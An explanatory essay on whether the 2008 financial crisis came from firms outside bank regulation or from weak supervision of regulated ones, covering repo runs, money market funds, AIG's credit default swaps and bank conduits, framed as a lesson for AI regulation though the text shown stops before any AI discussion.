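# Was the 2008 Financial Crisis a Failure of the Regulatory Perimeter or of Supervision Inside It, and What Follows for AI Regulation

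## The 2008 crisis and the two explanations of it

The financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 began with losses on American home loans and ended with governments in the United States and Europe rescuing many of the world's largest banks. The recession that followed was the worst since the 1930s. The United States lost 8.8 million jobs, half of them in the six months after the worst of the panic, according to the *Overview* of the period by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits. Estimates of the total cost to the US economy range from more than $10 trillion to $14 trillion.

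People still disagree about whether the damage in the 2008 crisis came from firms and markets that bank regulation did not reach or from poor oversight of banks that regulators were already watching. The two explanations call for different reforms, and lawmakers now face a similar choice between regulating more AI developers and watching the ones already covered more closely.

### Capital and leverage

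A bank pays for its assets mostly with borrowed money and partly with its owners' money, which is its capital. Losses come out of capital first. Leverage, the ratio of assets to capital, was very high before the crisis. Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, in *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis*, put it at 35 to 1 or more for some of the firms that failed.

At 35 to 1, a firm with $35 of assets has $1 of capital and $34 of debt, so a fall of 1/35, or just under 3 percent, in the value of its assets wipes out its capital. A rise of the same size doubles the owners' money, which is why high leverage was so profitable in good years. By one measure, the five big American investment banks ran at up to 40 to 1, according to the official inquiry quoted in Slate's *Hock Around the Clock*. At that ratio, a fall of 2.5 percent wipes out the capital.

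Smaller falls also do damage. If the $35 of assets loses 1 percent of its value, the firm has $34.65 of assets and 65 cents of capital, so its leverage rises to 53 to 1. To get back to 35 to 1 without raising new capital, it has to sell about $11.90 of assets, roughly a third of its total, and use the proceeds to pay down debt. When many firms hold the same assets and sell together, the price drops again and reduces the capital of other firms that hold them. The FDIC describes this happening in 2008, when overleveraged firms sold at fire-sale prices and those sales led to further writedowns under the accounting rules of the time.

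Many of these firms also borrowed overnight or for a few weeks and counted on renewing the loans. If short-term lenders refuse to renew, a firm can run out of cash within days even if its assets exceed its debts on paper. The former heads of Bear Stearns, Lehman Brothers, Citigroup and the insurer AIG all said afterwards that their firms had been solvent and that a run had destroyed or nearly destroyed them. Hennessey and colleagues found this unpersuasive because, in every case they examined, the losses were large enough to put solvency in serious doubt and give lenders a reason to run.

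### Securitization and CDOs

A lender can keep a mortgage and collect the payments, or sell it. In securitization, a financial firm buys thousands of mortgages, pools them, and sells bonds that pass the borrowers' payments on to investors. The bonds are divided into tranches, which are paid in a fixed order. The top tranche is paid first and earns the least interest, while the bottom tranche is paid last and takes the first losses. By 2006, a large share of the mortgages being securitized were subprime, meaning loans to borrowers with weak credit. Lenders made $600 billion of subprime loans that year, 23.5 percent of all new mortgages, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the panel Congress assigned to explain the crisis.

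The lower tranches were harder to sell than the top ones. Banks solved this with the collateralized debt obligation, or CDO, which bought lower tranches from many pools and issued new tranches against them. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The CDO Machine* recounts that rating agencies gave most of the new securities their highest grade, triple-A, although most of the underlying tranches had much lower grades. The agencies justified this by diversification, assuming that if one underlying tranche went bad, a second was very unlikely to go bad at the same time.

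An invented example shows how much the risk depended on that assumption. Suppose a CDO holds 100 lower tranches, each with a 5 percent chance of becoming worthless, and the CDO's top slice loses money only if more than 30 of them do. If the tranches fail independently, the chance of a loss to the top slice is less than one in a trillion. If all 100 fail or survive together, the chance is 5 percent, and the top slice loses everything when they fail. Lower tranches of subprime pools were much closer to the second case, because a nationwide fall in house prices hit all the pools at once.

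The safest-looking slice of a CDO was the super senior tranche, which ranked above even the triple-A bonds. It paid little interest, and the banks that assembled CDOs often kept it. Some of the largest losses fell on Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and the Swiss bank UBS, which had kept these tranches, and on AIG and other guarantors, which had promised for a fee to cover other investors' losses on them. AIG made this promise through credit default swaps, contracts that pay out when a named debt defaults. Securitization was supposed to spread mortgage risk across the world, but a good deal of it ended up concentrated in a few highly leveraged firms.

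### August 2007 to early 2009

American house prices stopped climbing in 2006, and borrowers who had planned to refinance began to default. In June 2007 Bear Stearns, one of the five big investment banks, pledged $3.2 billion to prop up one of its own hedge funds, according to the New York Fed's *Financial Turmoil Timeline*. On August 9 the French bank BNP Paribas froze three funds because it could not value the mortgage assets in them. Money and Banking's *Looking Back* (2017) dates the start of the crisis to that announcement. This is sensible, because from then on lenders could not tell who was holding the losses and began to pull back from everyone. German banks with American mortgage investments, including IKB and Sachsen LB, were also in trouble that summer, according to DW's chronology. In September the British mortgage lender Northern Rock took an emergency loan from the Bank of England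 and suffered a run by its depositors. Britain nationalized it in February 2008.

On March 13, 2008, Bear Stearns reported that its liquid assets had dropped by 88 percent. Three days later JPMorgan Chase agreed to buy the firm, with the help of a $29 billion loan from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Markets calmed for a while, but losses kept growing. By the end of August, banks and other institutions around the world had written down about $500 billion, according to the *79th Annual Report* of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organization of central banks. By then investors' concern had shifted from whether banks could find cash to whether they were solvent.

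September went as follows:

- **September 7.** The US government took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that stood behind much of the American mortgage market.
- **September 15.** Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy. Merrill Lynch had agreed over the weekend to sell itself to Bank of America.
- **September 16.** The Federal Reserve lent AIG $85 billion. The Reserve Primary Fund, a money market fund holding Lehman debt, fell below the $1 a share that its investors had taken for granted. Investors pulled $300 billion out of funds of its type within a week.
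- **September 21.** Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, the last two big independent investment banks, became bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve.
- **September 25.** Regulators closed Washington Mutual, which had $307 billion of assets. It remains the largest failure in the FDIC's history.
- **September 29.** The FDIC agreed to support a sale of Wachovia, another large deposit-taking bank. In Europe, governments nationalized Bradford & Bingley, put capital into Fortis and arranged credit for Hypo Real Estate, all on the same day.

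Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that 12 of the country's 13 most important financial institutions had been at serious risk. JPMorgan Chase was apparently the exception, as Institutional Investor reported in *JPM Alone Escaped Failure Risk*.

Accounts differ on which of these events set off the panic. The BIS treats Lehman's bankruptcy as the tipping point. Hennessey and colleagues call that too narrow and blame the quick succession of ten failures, near-failures and restructurings. Lehman was an investment bank, outside the rules for deposit-taking banks, so focusing on it favors the view that the trouble lay beyond bank regulation. The longer list includes Washington Mutual and Wachovia, which were already under bank supervision, so it gives some support to the view that supervision failed.

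In October 2008, Congress authorized $700 billion for the Troubled Asset Relief Program. About $245 billion of it went into the capital of financial institutions, and nine large banks agreed on October 14 to take the first of that money. That month the FDIC also began guaranteeing new bank debt, eventually more than $600 billion of it, and Britain announced its own package of capital and other support. Some banks still needed more. Citigroup got a special rescue on November 23 and Bank of America on January 16, 2009, and Britain raised its stake in Royal Bank of Scotland three days later. The panic faded early in 2009, though job losses continued for most of the year.

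### Regulation, supervision and the perimeter

Regulation means the written rules a firm must obey, such as a minimum amount of capital. Supervision is the continuing work of officials who examine a firm, judge its risks and make it change course. A firm can easily follow the rules and still take risks that call for supervision. Capital rules before the crisis required less capital for highly rated debt, so a bank could buy large amounts of triple-A CDO tranches and remain in full compliance. Only an official who examined those holdings and judged them too risky could have objected.

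The regulatory perimeter is the boundary between the firms or activities that a body of rules covers and those it does not. Each body of rules has its own perimeter, so a firm can be inside one and outside another. Carvajal, Dodd and colleagues (2009), in *The Perimeter of Financial Regulation*, an International Monetary Fund staff paper, point out that American investment banks had a regulator. It focused mostly on protecting investors and policing conduct, and much less on whether a firm might collapse. Counting those banks as "regulated" therefore gives a very different picture of the crisis from counting them as "unregulated".

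A firm counts as having failed here if it collapsed or would have collapsed without a rescue. Otherwise Citigroup and UBS would count as successes because no one closed them. Phil Angelides, the Commission's chairman, described its mandate in the same way at the House Committee on Financial Services' 2011 hearing on *The Final Report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission*. Applying this definition means guessing whether a rescued firm would have collapsed. Officials in 2008 had good reason to rescue firms that might have survived, because a needless bailout wastes public money but a mistaken refusal could have brought down the system. So a rescue tailored to one firm is decent evidence that the firm was failing, but the capital that nine banks took together in October is much weaker evidence that any one of them was.

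### Who holds which view

The perimeter account holds that the crisis came mainly from firms and activities outside bank regulation. Leaders of the G20, the group of large economies, leaned toward this view in November 2008, when they called for a review with special emphasis on unregulated institutions, instruments and markets. Carvajal and colleagues made the case for it. Before the crisis, officials had defended a narrow perimeter by arguing that investors would restrain unregulated firms, that only banks could endanger the whole system, and that supervising banks would reveal any risks their customers were taking. The crisis undermined all three arguments. Unregulated vehicles bought long-term assets with short-term loans, and investors did not stop them. Lehman was not a deposit-taking bank, yet its failure shook the whole financial system.

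Carvajal and colleagues also thought that better oversight of the banks would not have been enough. Tighter rules for firms inside the regulatory perimeter strengthen the incentive to move risk outside it, so a regulator who only tightens those rules may just relocate the problem.

The supervision account mainly blames poor rules and poor oversight of firms already inside the regulatory perimeter. Its best-known statement comes from the majority of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. The majority also found gaps in the oversight of shadow banking (bank-like lending outside bank regulation) and of privately traded derivatives, which a 2000 law had put beyond regulators' reach. But it still held regulators responsible: "They had ample power in many arenas and they chose not to use it." The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could have required investment banks to hold more capital,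 and the New York Fed and other agencies could have reined in Citigroup. The Federal Reserve could have set nationwide mortgage lending standards, but did not do so in time.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Report, the most-cited official verdict on the crisis, supports both explanations without ranking them. The six commissioners appointed by Democrats signed it, and the four appointed by Republicans dissented. One dissenter, Peter Wallison, wrote alone and blamed government housing policy. The other three, including Keith Hennessey, rejected both "too little regulation" and "too much regulation" as explanations. They thought a firm's legal form and regulator mattered less than the concentrated bets on housing and badly managed funding that the failed firms shared, and they pointed to similar failures across Europe under different regulatory regimes.

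### Sorting the cases

Arguments about the crisis often go wrong over individual firms, which one writer cites as examples of a gap in the rules and another as examples of a regulator's failure to act. Sorting the cases into three groups helps. Some firms and vehicles were outside the perimeter, with no regulator responsible for their soundness. Others were nominally covered, meaning that they had a regulator in law but it lacked the powers, staff or will to restrain them. The rest were inside the perimeter and supervised by officials who examined them regularly and could order changes.

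The middle group is needed for cases like the investment banks, which had a regulator in law, the SEC, that did not restrain them. The majority wrote that the SEC could have demanded more capital from these firms and did not, which would make this a failure of will. The three dissenters described the SEC's program for the firms as voluntary and concluded that no regulator could force them to build up capital or cash, which would make it a lack of power.

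Identifying the cause takes more than the label. We also have to ask whether bringing the firm inside the regulatory perimeter, or supervising it better, would have changed the outcome. Suppose bank-style rules had applied to an investment bank with leverage of 35 to 1. If those rules had forced it down to 20 to 1, it could have absorbed a fall of 5 percent in the value of its assets instead of 3, which would support the perimeter explanation. But if the rules had treated its triple-A mortgage securities as nearly riskless, it could have kept the same portfolio and failed on the same day. For a bank already inside the perimeter, the question is whether its supervisors saw the danger, or could have seen it, in time to act, and whether they had the power to do so.

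Some cases fit both explanations. A supervised bank could set up a lightly regulated vehicle and promise to support it, and when the vehicle's lenders withdrew their money, the bank took the loss. Regulating the vehicle might have prevented that, and so might a supervisor asking the bank what it had promised.

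## Runs and derivatives outside bank regulation

The best evidence for the perimeter account comes from the markets for short-term funding and credit derivatives. Investment banks and other firms borrowed overnight to hold long-term assets, much as banks do, but without deposit insurance or bank capital rules. AIG sold protection against defaults like an insurer without holding an insurer's reserves.

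### A repo run, step by step

American depositors mostly stopped running on their banks after the government began insuring deposits in the 1930s. But in 2007 the insurance limit was $100,000 for most accounts, so a company or pension fund with $500 million in cash had almost no protection. Gorton and Metrick (2012) argue in *Securitized banking and the run on repo* that repo met this need, with collateral protecting large investors the way insurance protects small ones.

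A repo is a short-term loan in the form of a sale. The borrower sells a security and agrees to buy it back, often the next day, for slightly more. If the borrower fails to pay, American bankruptcy law lets the lender sell the security at once instead of waiting with the other creditors. For further protection, the lender lends less than the security is worth. The gap, as a fraction of the security's value C, is called the haircut. For a loan of F, the haircut is h = 1 − F/C.

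Suppose an investment bank holds $100 million of mortgage bonds and its lenders require a 5 percent haircut, so it borrows $95 million and puts in $5 million of its own. The loan falls due every morning, and the lenders renew it each time.

Then the lenders get nervous, perhaps because they have heard that similar bonds are losing value or that the borrower is in trouble. Even lenders who think the bonds are sound may pull back if they worry about having to sell them in a market with few buyers. Some lenders refuse to renew, and the rest ask for a haircut of 25 percent. The same bonds now raise only $75 million, so the investment bank has to find $20 million that day.

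If the borrower has no spare cash, it has to sell bonds. At the new 25% haircut, its own $5 million can support only $20 million of bonds ($5 million ÷ 0.25), so it sells the other $80 million and pays the loan down from $95 million to $15 million.

That assumes the bank can sell the bonds at the old price. If they have lost 2 percent, the bank's own money is down to $3 million, which supports $12 million of bonds, so it has to sell $86 million. If they have lost 5 percent, the bank has none of its own money left. The fire sale also leads lenders to other holders of the bonds to ask for bigger haircuts.

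A real firm also has liquid reserves. With $20 million of spare cash, the firm in the example wouldn't have to sell anything. But Hennessey and colleagues found that these reserves ran out within days at each failing firm they examined.

### How large the parallel system was

In his speech *Reducing Systemic Risk in a Dynamic Financial System*, Timothy Geithner (2008), then president of the New York Fed, described a second financial system that had grown up beside the banks. In early 2007, off-balance-sheet vehicles and similar arrangements held about $2.2 trillion of assets. Overnight loans in tri-party repo, where a clearing bank stands between borrower and lender, financed another $2.5 trillion. Hedge funds held about $1.8 trillion, and the five big investment banks had combined balance sheets of $4 trillion. The whole American banking system had about $10 trillion of assets.

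Geithner's figures add up to $10.5 trillion, but they overlap, because the investment banks financed some of their assets in the repo market. He used a figure of $8 trillion when he testified to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, according to Banker & Tradesman's *Geithner Need Tougher Rules for Shadow Banking*. Other estimates are much higher. Pozsar, Adrian and colleagues (2010) estimated about $20 trillion for 2008 in a study for the New York Fed. In their 2013 version, shadow banks' liabilities peaked at $22 trillion in June 2007, according to Central Banking's *NY Fed study says shadow banks are here to stay*.

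Much of the difference comes from whether loans between financial firms are counted. Suppose a hedge fund borrows $1 from a dealer, which borrows it from a second dealer, which borrows it from a money market fund. The chain contains $3 of repo loans gross but only $1 net, because only $1 of cash came from outside. Adair Turner, then chairman of Britain's Financial Services Authority, considered both totals useful in his speech *Shadow Banking and Financial Instability*. The gross total matters for stability because a run can start at any link, while the net total better indicates how much credit reached households and businesses.

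Even by low estimates, this system was nearly as big as the banks. It was also in public view, which is why Geithner told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that "shadow" was the wrong word for it.

### How much of the repo market ran

Gorton and Metrick collected the haircuts that dealers charged each other on nine types of collateral, leaving out Treasury securities. The average was zero in early 2007 and nearly 50 percent at its peak in late 2008. It varied widely by type:

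| Collateral | Average haircut, first half of 2007 | Second half of 2007 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate bonds rated AA to AAA | 0% | 0% | 0.9% |
| Bonds backed by car loans, credit cards or student loans | 0% | 0.9% | 9.5% |
| Mortgage bonds rated AA to AAA | 0% | 1.8% | 17.1% |
| CDOs rated AA to AAA | 0% | 8.3% | 53.5% |
| Subprime bonds and others without a market price | 0% | 7.7% | 68.0% |

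The second row is the most relevant to a theory of runs because lenders also pulled back from bonds backed by car loans and credit cards, which had no direct connection to house prices. Gorton and Metrick found that the spreads on these bonds moved much more closely with fears about the banks than with the price of subprime mortgages. They present this only as a correlation.

To show what higher haircuts could do, they assumed a repo market of $10 trillion, in which an average haircut of 20 percent would leave borrowers $2 trillion short. But nobody knows how large the market was, and the haircuts come from only part of it. The International Capital Market Association (ICMA), a trade body, considers the calibration fundamentally flawed.

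The most serious challenge came from *Sizing Up Repo* (Krishnamurthy, Nagel and Orlov, 2014), which measured repo lending using thousands of loans in money market funds' filings and survey data on securities lenders, institutions that lend out bonds and shares and reinvest the cash they receive as collateral. Before the crisis, these two groups financed only $196 billion of privately issued asset-backed securities through repo, about 4 percent of the total outstanding. By early 2009 this lending had fallen by $182 billion, to almost nothing. That looks like a run, but a small one compared with the $662 billion fall over the same period in asset-backed commercial paper, short-term debt that investment vehicles issued to buy loans and securities.

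Haircuts also rose much less in their data, from 3 or 4 percent to between 5 and 7 percent on private asset-backed securities and corporate bonds. *Repo Runs* (Copeland, Martin and Walker, 2011) had likewise found stable haircuts and funding for most borrowers in confidential data on the tri-party market.

The two sets of haircuts conflict less than they appear to, because they come from different markets. Gorton and Metrick's come from bilateral repo, where dealers and hedge funds trade directly and can renegotiate every loan. Tri-party haircuts are set in custody agreements that the parties rarely revise, so a worried lender tends to stop lending altogether rather than raise the haircut. Steady haircuts in the tri-party market are therefore weak evidence that lenders were calm.

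Gorton, Metrick and Ross (2020) replied in *Who Ran on Repo?* that Krishnamurthy and colleagues had studied the wrong lenders. Net repo funding to American banks and dealers fell by $914 billion between mid-2007 and early 2009, more than half of the total. Money market funds lent more over that period, but reported lending from abroad dropped from $519 billion to $53 billion. The "statistical discrepancy" in the official accounts, the gap between what borrowers reported owing and what lenders reported lending, also shrank by $569 billion. Gorton and colleagues think that hedge funds, offshore institutions and other lenders that report to no one made up most of this gap. They may well be right, but the gap also includes any measurement errors in the accounts.

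Newer data complicate their case. Copeland and Martin (2021), in *Repo Over the Financial Crisis*, distinguished between repo that dealers use to borrow cash and repo they use to obtain particular securities for trading. In the second half of 2008, repo backed by Treasury securities fell by $472 billion and all other repo by $328 billion. Panicked lenders should have preferred Treasuries to any other collateral. Copeland and Martin concluded that much of the decline came from dealers cutting back their trading, and they found no sign that clients left the riskier dealers faster. They did find that funding for lower-quality collateral was lost.

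There was a run on risky collateral, though it was probably smaller than the haircuts alone suggest. It could still do great damage because it hit a few firms especially hard. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found the losses concentrated at dealers that had relied most on private collateral, including Merrill Lynch, Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs and Citigroup. The same dealers then borrowed the most from the Federal Reserve's emergency programs. *The Run on Repo and the Fed's Response* (Gorton, Laarits and Metrick, 2018) found a similar pattern by type of collateral, with borrowers taking more of a security to the Fed when private lenders raised its haircut.

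Before March 2008, investment banks could not normally borrow from the Fed as deposit-taking banks could. People who blame the regulatory perimeter count this as part of the gap, with some reason, since the run on Bear Stearns took only days. But Lehman had access to the Fed's new lending program from March onward and still failed in September. Emergency loans help a firm whose lenders wrongly doubt its solvency, and Lehman's lenders had good reasons to doubt it.

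The perimeter account can hold even if repo was not the biggest run. Krishnamurthy and colleagues estimate that total short-term funding for private asset-backed securities shrank by $1.4 trillion, and none of it had deposit insurance. Turner notes that new mortgage securitization collapsed as completely in Britain as in the United States, even though losses on British mortgages were low and forecasters expected almost all the senior tranches to pay in full. The British market collapsed because the vehicles that had bought the bonds with short-term money could no longer borrow.

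### The Reserve Primary Fund

Money market funds take cash from households and companies and lend it for short periods. The SEC regulates them as mutual funds, but in 2008 they did not have to hold capital and their investors had no insurance. Investors still treated them like bank accounts, because a fund could price its shares at $1 as long as their real value was within half a cent of that.

Redeeming shares at a fixed $1 invites a run as soon as a money market fund suffers a noticeable loss. The Reserve Primary Fund had about $62 billion of assets, including $785 million of Lehman debt. If that debt was worthless, each share was worth 98.7 cents, and any investor who redeemed at $1 left the loss to the others. If the holders of half the shares had done so, the remaining shares would have been worth 97.5 cents.

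After the panic in asset-backed commercial paper in August 2007, at least 44 money market funds had already needed significant support from the firms that ran them, according to Gorton, Metrick and Ross. That support kept the funds' price at $1, so investors had little reason to think it could fall. This time the sponsor did not cover the loss. Withdrawals spread to funds that held no Lehman debt, and the run stopped only after the Treasury offered on September 19 to guarantee money fund shares.

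Investors were mostly looking for somewhere safer. Krishnamurthy and colleagues cite figures showing that, from September to December 2008, taxable funds that bought only government debt took in $489 billion, while other taxable funds lost $234 billion. This left less money for the companies and banks that had been borrowing from the second group.

This episode is perhaps the clearest support for the perimeter account. Lehman's short-term debt carried a top rating until the bankruptcy, so the fund could hold it under the SEC's rules. A capital buffer of 1.3 percent, far less than any bank had to hold, would have covered the fund's entire loss on that debt.

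### The dispute over "shadow banking"

The New York Fed's *Assessing the Shadow Banking System* (2013) defines shadow banks as intermediaries that turn short-term borrowing into long-term lending, and risky loans into apparently safe and easily sold securities, without explicit access to the public support that banks have. Hennessey and colleagues objected to the term because people use it for things as different as tri-party repo, hedge funds, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, money market funds and credit default swaps, and they thought each should be diagnosed separately.

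This is a good objection to using the term as an explanation. Hedge funds account for $1.8 trillion of Geithner's total, but governments rescued none of them in September 2008. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had their own regulator. A credit default swap isn't a form of funding. Geithner didn't want to treat all these alike either. In the same speech, he called capital requirements for hedge funds neither desirable nor feasible, and proposed limiting their borrowing by supervising the banks that lent to them.

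But the grouping is useful for understanding runs. A repo borrower, a money market fund and an issuer of asset-backed commercial paper can all fail because lenders want their cash back on the same day, and none had a public guarantee to calm those lenders.

The more damaging criticism is that much of this activity belonged to regulated banks all along. Melanie Fein, a former Federal Reserve lawyer whose clients include banks and mutual funds, argues in *The Shadow Banking Charade* (2013) that shadow banking grew up mainly inside the regulated banking system, with the encouragement of bank regulators, and that they began calling it an outside force only after it had gone wrong. Ben Bernanke had told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission nearly the opposite, describing shadow banks as institutions other than regulated deposit-takers and mostly beyond consistent oversight.

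Fein's clients had an interest in opposing new rules for money market funds, but officials with no such interest accepted much of the argument. Turner thought shadow banking should not be seen as a separate, parallel system, because banks sponsored its vehicles, originated many of its loans and borrowed from its funds. Geithner said in 2008 that banks could not absorb the run partly because they had promised to support so many of the troubled vehicles.

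This weakens the perimeter account more in some markets than in others. Commercial banks had usually promised to support asset-backed commercial paper, so the largest run in Krishnamurthy and colleagues' figures hit firms that already had bank supervisors. Bear Stearns and Lehman, by contrast, were overseen only through the SEC's voluntary program. Gorton and Metrick also point out that commercial banks got only a small part of their funding from repo, whereas the big investment banks used it to finance roughly half of their assets.

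### The Commodity Futures Modernization Act

A swap is a private contract in which two parties exchange payments that depend on something such as an interest rate or a company's default. Before 2000, American law was unclear about whether some swaps counted as futures. This mattered because futures had to trade on regulated exchanges, and a court might refuse to enforce a private contract that should have traded on one. In 1993 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, exempted many swaps, but doubts remained.

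In May 1998 the CFTC's chair, Brooksley Born, published a paper asking whether the growing derivatives market needed more rules. Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan and SEC chairman Arthur Levitt objected publicly, and Congress temporarily stopped the CFTC from acting. After Born left, a working group of the same agencies advised Congress to exempt swaps between sophisticated parties. Congress did so in December 2000 with the Commodity Futures Modernization Act.

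The Act took most financial swaps between large institutions and other qualified parties out of the CFTC's reach. The SEC lost the power to write preventive rules for swaps on securities, though it could still pursue fraud. The Act also overrode state gambling laws that might have made some swaps unenforceable. State insurance law could still have required sellers of credit default swaps to hold reserves, as insurers must, but New York's insurance department had decided earlier in 2000 that a credit default swap was not insurance if it paid out whether or not the buyer had suffered a loss.

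Bank supervisors still oversaw the risk when a bank sold swaps, but no federal rule now required a seller outside banking to post collateral, hold reserves or even report the contract publicly. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the face value of credit default swaps grew from $6.4 trillion at the end of 2004 to $58.2 trillion at the end of 2007. The real exposure was much smaller because many contracts offset each other, but neither regulators nor traders could see who owed what to whom.

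### AIG's swaps

A credit default swap can ruin its seller before anything defaults. In a hypothetical contract, a bank owns $100 million of a super senior CDO tranche and pays an insurer's trading subsidiary 0.12 percent a year, or $120,000, for protection. If the tranche defaults, the seller covers the loss. Even without a default, the seller has to post collateral whenever the tranche's market value falls by more than 4 percent.

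Suppose the tranche drops to 90 cents on the dollar. The loss in value is $10 million, the first $4 million is below the threshold, and the seller has to hand over $6 million in cash, which equals 50 years of fees. A rating agency then downgrades the seller, which lowers the threshold to zero under the contract. The seller owes another $4 million that day, although the tranche's price hasn't changed. If the tranche recovers, the seller gets the cash back, but the seller has to stay in business until then.

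AIG Financial Products, a subsidiary with offices in Connecticut and London, sold this kind of protection. AIG's annual report for 2007 listed $527 billion of swaps on super senior tranches. Banks, mostly in Europe, had bought $379 billion of these, or 72 percent, to lower their capital requirements. Under the international rules of the time, a bank needed $8 of capital for every $100 of ordinary corporate loans. If it bought protection from another bank, it needed only $1.60 for every $100 covered. AIG's swaps qualified for this treatment because a French bank it owned, Banque AIG, wrote the contracts.

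These swaps caused few losses. The trouble came from another $78 billion of swaps on CDOs made up of mortgage bonds and other asset-backed securities, about $61 billion of which had some exposure to subprime loans. AIG had decided around the end of 2005 to stop taking on more subprime risk, but it kept its existing exposure and did not hedge it.

Goldman Sachs, one of the biggest buyers, asked for $1.8 billion of collateral in July 2007. AIG disputed the prices behind the demand, which was easy to do because the CDOs hardly traded, and paid $450 million in August. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that AIG's chief executive, finance chief and chief risk officer had not known about the collateral terms until such calls began. The company's models estimated losses from defaults and left collateral calls out. (Gary Gorton, of the repo studies, had built them as a consultant. The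 Wall Street Journal reported in 2008 that AIG had not asked him to assess this risk.)

By the end of July 2008, AIG had posted $16.5 billion in collateral against the swaps. On September 15, the day Lehman filed for bankruptcy, the three main rating agencies downgraded AIG, which triggered about $13 billion in further collateral calls. AIG's insurance companies, which state regulators supervised, also lost about $21 billion that year on mortgage securities they had bought with cash from lending out their own bonds. On September 16, the Federal Reserve gave AIG a rescue loan, and the government received a 79.9 percent stake in the company. Total support for AIG later peaked at about $182 billion, though the government eventually got back more than it had put in.

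In November the New York Fed financed a vehicle that bought most of the CDOs the swaps covered, with a face value of about $62 billion. AIG's customers received full value, counting the collateral they kept. AIG could not pay what it owed on the protection it had sold them, so taxpayers took on the risk.

### What AIG's regulator could do

AIG's federal regulator was the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which was responsible for the whole group because AIG owned a savings bank, or thrift. The thrift had about $1 billion of assets, roughly 0.1 percent of AIG's total. Yet Bernanke told the Senate in March 2009 that AIG had "exploited a huge gap in the regulatory system" and that nobody had overseen its Financial Products unit.

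By law, the OTS could examine AIG and its subsidiaries, demand reports and restrict activities that threatened the thrift. It had also presented itself to European authorities as the supervisor of the entire group, because European Union rules required foreign financial groups to have one. But it had no fixed capital requirement for such groups, and it was used to supervising mortgage lenders. Its officials generally saw their job as protecting the thrift, and AIG's swaps seemed to have little bearing on it.

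The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) examined AIG Financial Products but paid little attention to its credit default swaps until the collateral calls began. In March 2008 the OTS lowered AIG's supervisory rating and criticized its controls, but did not make AIG raise cash or reduce the swap portfolio. John Reich, who ran the agency, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that as late as September 2008 he had no idea how large AIG's liability on the swaps was.

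Six months after the rescue, the acting director of the OTS, Scott Polakoff, told a Senate committee that the OTS should have stopped AIG from selling these swaps before December 2005. He did not claim that it lacked the authority to do so. His testimony is hard to reconcile with Bernanke's description. The Commission's majority agreed with Polakoff and blamed both the 2000 Act and the OTS, while Hennessey and colleagues attributed AIG's failure partly to "ineffective regulation and supervision".

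AIG was therefore nominally covered, but the gap Bernanke described was real in one respect. Without the 2000 Act, another agency might have set collateral or reporting rules for the swaps themselves, whoever sold them. Instead, oversight of the swaps depended on a thrift regulator noticing the danger and using a general power in a business it did not know well.

### Whether swaps caused the crisis

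The economist René Stulz concluded in *Credit Default Swaps and the Credit Crisis* (2010) that credit default swaps did not cause the dramatic events of 2008. In his account, the private market for these swaps worked well through much of the first year of the crisis. When Lehman went bankrupt, traders feared huge payments on about $72 billion of registered swaps on its debt, but after offsetting claims only $5.2 billion changed hands, and the market settled without a major failure.

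Hennessey and colleagues also preferred to blame people and institutions rather than instruments. They noted that a swap creates no net loss, since one side gains what the other loses, and that derivatives unrelated to credit played no meaningful part in the crisis. The mortgages underlying AIG's contracts were bad, and AIG would have lost money on them even if it had bought the CDOs instead.

But AIG would have needed $78 billion to buy them. It could sell the swaps with almost no money down, and derivatives regulation might have changed that. If a rule had required sellers to set aside 5 percent of the face value from the start, AIG would have needed $3.9 billion, which would have cost $195 million a year at an interest rate of 5 percent. At the fee in the invented contract, the swaps would have earned about $94 million. AIG would have had to charge much more or sell much less.

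The kind of rule matters. A regulator that relied on the triple-A ratings, as the bank capital rules did, might have required a fraction of 1 percent and left the business as profitable as before.

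## How regulated banks used off-balance-sheet vehicles to hold less capital

Banks had set up most of the conduits, the vehicles that issued asset-backed commercial paper. Regulators largely ignored the conduits' assets when they set banks' capital requirements. The banks had guaranteed most of the paper, so when lenders stopped buying it, the losses fell on the banks, which held little or no capital against those losses.

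### A conduit, step by step

A bank sets up and runs a conduit, which is a separate legal entity. Suppose the conduit buys $10 billion of assets that take three to five years to pay off, such as mortgage bonds, car loans and bills owed to the bank's corporate customers. It pays for them by selling commercial paper that matures in 30 days or less, mostly to money market funds. As each batch matures, the conduit repays it with cash from selling a new one.

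Money market funds want commercial paper with a top rating. Conduit paper gets that rating because the bank has to buy the conduit's assets at face value or lend it the money if the conduit cannot sell new paper.

Then investors start to worry about mortgage bonds and stop renewing. In the first week $2.5 billion of paper matures. The conduit has no cash, so the bank pays $2.5 billion for assets whose value has dropped 5 percent, to $2.375 billion. After four weeks all the paper has matured, and the bank has had to find $10 billion to buy assets now worth $9.5 billion. The investors have all their money back and the bank has lost $500 million.

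The run on conduit paper began on August 9, 2007, when BNP Paribas froze three of its funds. *Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) reports that the premium on overnight conduit paper over the Federal Reserve's main interest rate rose from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points within a day. The amount outstanding fell from $1.3 trillion in July to $833 billion in December.

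### The four kinds of guarantee

Banks and other sponsors used four kinds of guarantee, which protected investors to different degrees. The capital column below gives the American rules before July 2004. The last column gives the share of the paper outstanding in July 2007 that had defaulted by the end of 2008.

| Guarantee | What the guarantor promised | Capital charge | Share of paper, January 2007 | Defaulted |
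|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | To repay the paper whatever happened to the assets | Same as for assets on the balance sheet | 13% | 0% |
| Liquidity | To repay unless the assets were in default | None | 61% | 0% |
| Extendible notes | The same, but the conduit could put off repayment, usually by up to 60 days | None | 19% | 7.4% |
| Structured investment vehicle (SIV) | To repay only part of the vehicle's debt | None | 7% | 16.6% |

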